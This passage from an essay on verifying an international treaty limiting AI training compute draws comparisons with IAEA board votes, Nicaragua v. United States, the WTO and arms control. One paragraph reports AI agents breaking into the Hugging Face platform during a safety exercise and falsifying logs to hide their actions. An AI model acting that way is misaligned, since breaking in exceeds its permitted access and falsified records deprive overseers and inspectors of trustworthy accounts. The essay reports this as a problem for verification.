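An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second. At full capacity, 20,000 of them would do 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations in ten days, about 17 times the limit. The accuser might estimate the number of chips from purchase records and satellite images, and the time from the building's electricity use. The accused government could accept these estimates and say that the company was using the chips to answer customers' questions. The company would have stayed within the limit if it had used less than 6 per cent of the chips' capacity for training. The board would be arguing mainly about u, the share of capacity used for training, which is hard to judge from outside the building.

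To settle such a dispute, inspectors would need the company's records, the finished model or reliable meters on the chips. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, such meters are not yet good enough for governments to rely on. The accuser might offer stolen computer logs instead, but these are much easier to forge than uranium particles.

An AI agency should have its own measurements before it endorses evidence from a country's rival. The IAEA had such measurements in North Korea and, to a lesser extent, in Syria. Without them, the AI agency's head could report only that the agency was unable to verify compliance. An AI treaty could let the agency's board act on such a report, as paragraph 19 of the standard safeguards agreement does for the IAEA Board.

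In September 2005 the United States and its allies held 16 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's Board. If an AI board had the same members and China were accused, those 16 votes would be enough to find it in noncompliance unless at least 16 of the other 19 members voted no. If the United States were accused and its allies stood by it, a finding would need the votes of 17 of the other 19. The board's membership alone would therefore make the United States much safer from a finding than China.

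A large bloc could also prevent a vote. The IAEA's Board needs 24 members present, so the accused state and 11 other members could block a finding by staying away.

Real alliances are looser than this, and Britain or Japan might fear a dangerous American AI system as much as a Chinese one. An AI agency might also distribute its seats differently. But governments have backed their allies even in less important disputes, so the accusers would need unusually clear evidence to win over America's partners.

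The accused country could pressure many board members because they would depend on it for technology or raw materials. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to AsiaOne. China also has leverage through its raw materials. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

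Neither government took these measures because of a vote, but either could threaten similar ones before a vote. A country that rents out data centres full of American chips would think carefully before voting against the United States. A promise can sway a vote as well as a threat can, as India's 2005 vote on Iran suggests.

If the finding passed, the board could report it to the Security Council. The accused country could not stop the Council from discussing it, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. The UN Charter also requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement. It has no such rule for sanctions, so the United States or China could veto any sanctions against itself.

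### Nicaragua v. United States

The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, has ruled against the United States, a permanent member of the Security Council, and the United States refused to comply. Nicaragua had sued it in April 1984 for mining Nicaraguan harbours and arming the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government.

The United States had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in 1946 and had promised six months' notice before ending that acceptance. Three days before Nicaragua filed its case, the United States tried to exclude Central American disputes with immediate effect. The judges ruled that it had to give the six months' notice. In January 1985 the United States stopped taking part in the case, and that October it gave notice that it was withdrawing its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction.

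On 27 June 1986 the Court ruled, by 12 votes to three on the main points, that the United States had unlawfully used force and intervened in Nicaragua and owed compensation. Because the United States was absent, the judges had to satisfy themselves about the facts, and they weighed the evidence carefully. They gave particular weight to American officials' own statements and treated press reports with caution. They did not hold the United States responsible for all the contras' abuses, because the evidence did not show that it had "effective control" of the operations in which they were committed.

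It could not enforce the judgment. In October 1986, 11 members of the Security Council supported a resolution calling for full compliance, but the United States vetoed it. The General Assembly made the same call by 94 votes to three, but it has no power to impose sanctions. Congress approved another $100 million for the contras that year. The United States never paid compensation, and in 1991 a new Nicaraguan government that had better relations with the United States dropped the case.

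Nicaragua won because the United States had consented to the Court's authority decades earlier and could not withdraw its consent immediately. An AI agreement would need a similar commitment, with a notice period for withdrawal long enough for inspectors to finish an investigation.

Judges are also freer than ambassadors, who vote as their governments instruct. But governments too have found against a permanent member of the UN Security Council. In May 2025 the 36-state council of the International Civil Aviation Organization decided that Russia had broken its obligations under international air law when a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. The case was unusually favourable to the accusers, because Russia had lost its seat on the council in 2022 and a Dutch-led team had spent years investigating. Russia rejected the decision.

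A powerful state can also disable a tribunal it dislikes. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) suggests learning from the binding dispute settlement of the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose panels have ruled against both the United States and China. But the United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which now has no members and has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A state that loses before a panel can therefore avoid a final ruling by appealing.

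### What a finding without sanctions could do

Other countries could act on a finding without the Security Council. A finding against China might persuade the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea to stop selling it equipment that the United States already wants them to withhold. It would be harder to put similar pressure on the United States. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but it depends on American military support and would be very unlikely to cut off American companies.

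A finding could matter more in the United States than in China. In November 2026 Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development, according to VOA. If inspectors reported that an American company had broken an agreement, legislators like her could cite firmer evidence than warnings about the future. Chinese leaders face much less public opposition of this kind.

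The accused government might also blame the company. It could fine the company, let inspectors watch the model being deleted, and ask the board to report the matter for information only, as the IAEA's Board did with Libya. The breach would end and the government would save face, which is a better result than a vetoed resolution.

But a finding of noncompliance carries a serious risk, because under the general law of treaties a material breach by one party can entitle another to suspend its own obligations. If the board found that China had carried out a prohibited training run, the United States might claim the right to do the same. A government tired of the limits could even seek a finding for this purpose. The accused country might also cut back inspections, as Iran did, so the agreement should make the most important monitoring legally binding from the start.

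For the same reason, a board might do the most good by clearing an innocent state quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. With a lead that small, a government could decide within weeks that it had to resume training if it believed a false accusation.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

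Governments broadly agree that nuclear weapons are dangerous, but they have no such consensus about advanced AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, contrasts this lack of consensus with the unified response to the bombing of Hiroshima. A government that doubts that AI is dangerous has less reason to offend a powerful supplier over a training run that has harmed nobody.

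Private companies also do much of the AI development, and a government might not know what they were training. Most of the undeclared nuclear activity in the IAEA's cases, by contrast, took place in state institutes or military projects. The draft by Scher and colleagues addresses the legal side of this problem by making each state promise not to permit prohibited training runs anywhere in its jurisdiction. An accuser would then not have to prove that the government controlled the company, as Nicaragua had to prove that the United States controlled the contras.

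VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that, according to Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, even the planned incident channel would require both governments to make their big AI companies report serious incidents. The article also says that nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. If AI systems can falsify logs, inspectors could not fully trust even an honest company's records.

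The recognised nuclear powers have mostly used the IAEA to check on other countries, but an AI agreement would have to restrain the United States and China, the two leaders in AI. Bilateral arms control treaties are a closer precedent, and under those each side usually judged the other's compliance. In 2014 the United States announced that Russia had broken a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Russia denied it, no neutral body ruled on the dispute, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

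American and Chinese officials already manage other dangers bilaterally. A military working group met in Shanghai in November 2026 to discuss unsafe encounters, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The two governments would probably find it easier to extend such arrangements to AI than to let 33 other countries vote on their conduct.

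The evidence available to inspectors would also differ. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that an "IAEA for AI" would copy the Agency's institutions without their scientific basis, because inspectors can measure nuclear material but have no equivalent test for what an AI system can do. Limits on computing power partly avoid this problem, since inspectors can count chips. But the limits go out of date, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues.

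The IAEA's Board made its second finding against Iran nearly 31 months after its November 2022 demand. At the estimated rate, the computation needed to train a given AI model would fall about 17-fold in that time. A model that had required a prohibited training run of just over 10²⁴ FLOP would then need about 6 × 10²² FLOP, which the draft allows with approval.

Scher and colleagues want to slow this trend by banning much AI research, which would be even harder to inspect than chips. They would also let the head of the technical staff tighten the limits immediately in an emergency. After 30 days, however, either the United States or China could veto the change, even if its own researchers had just found the more efficient method.
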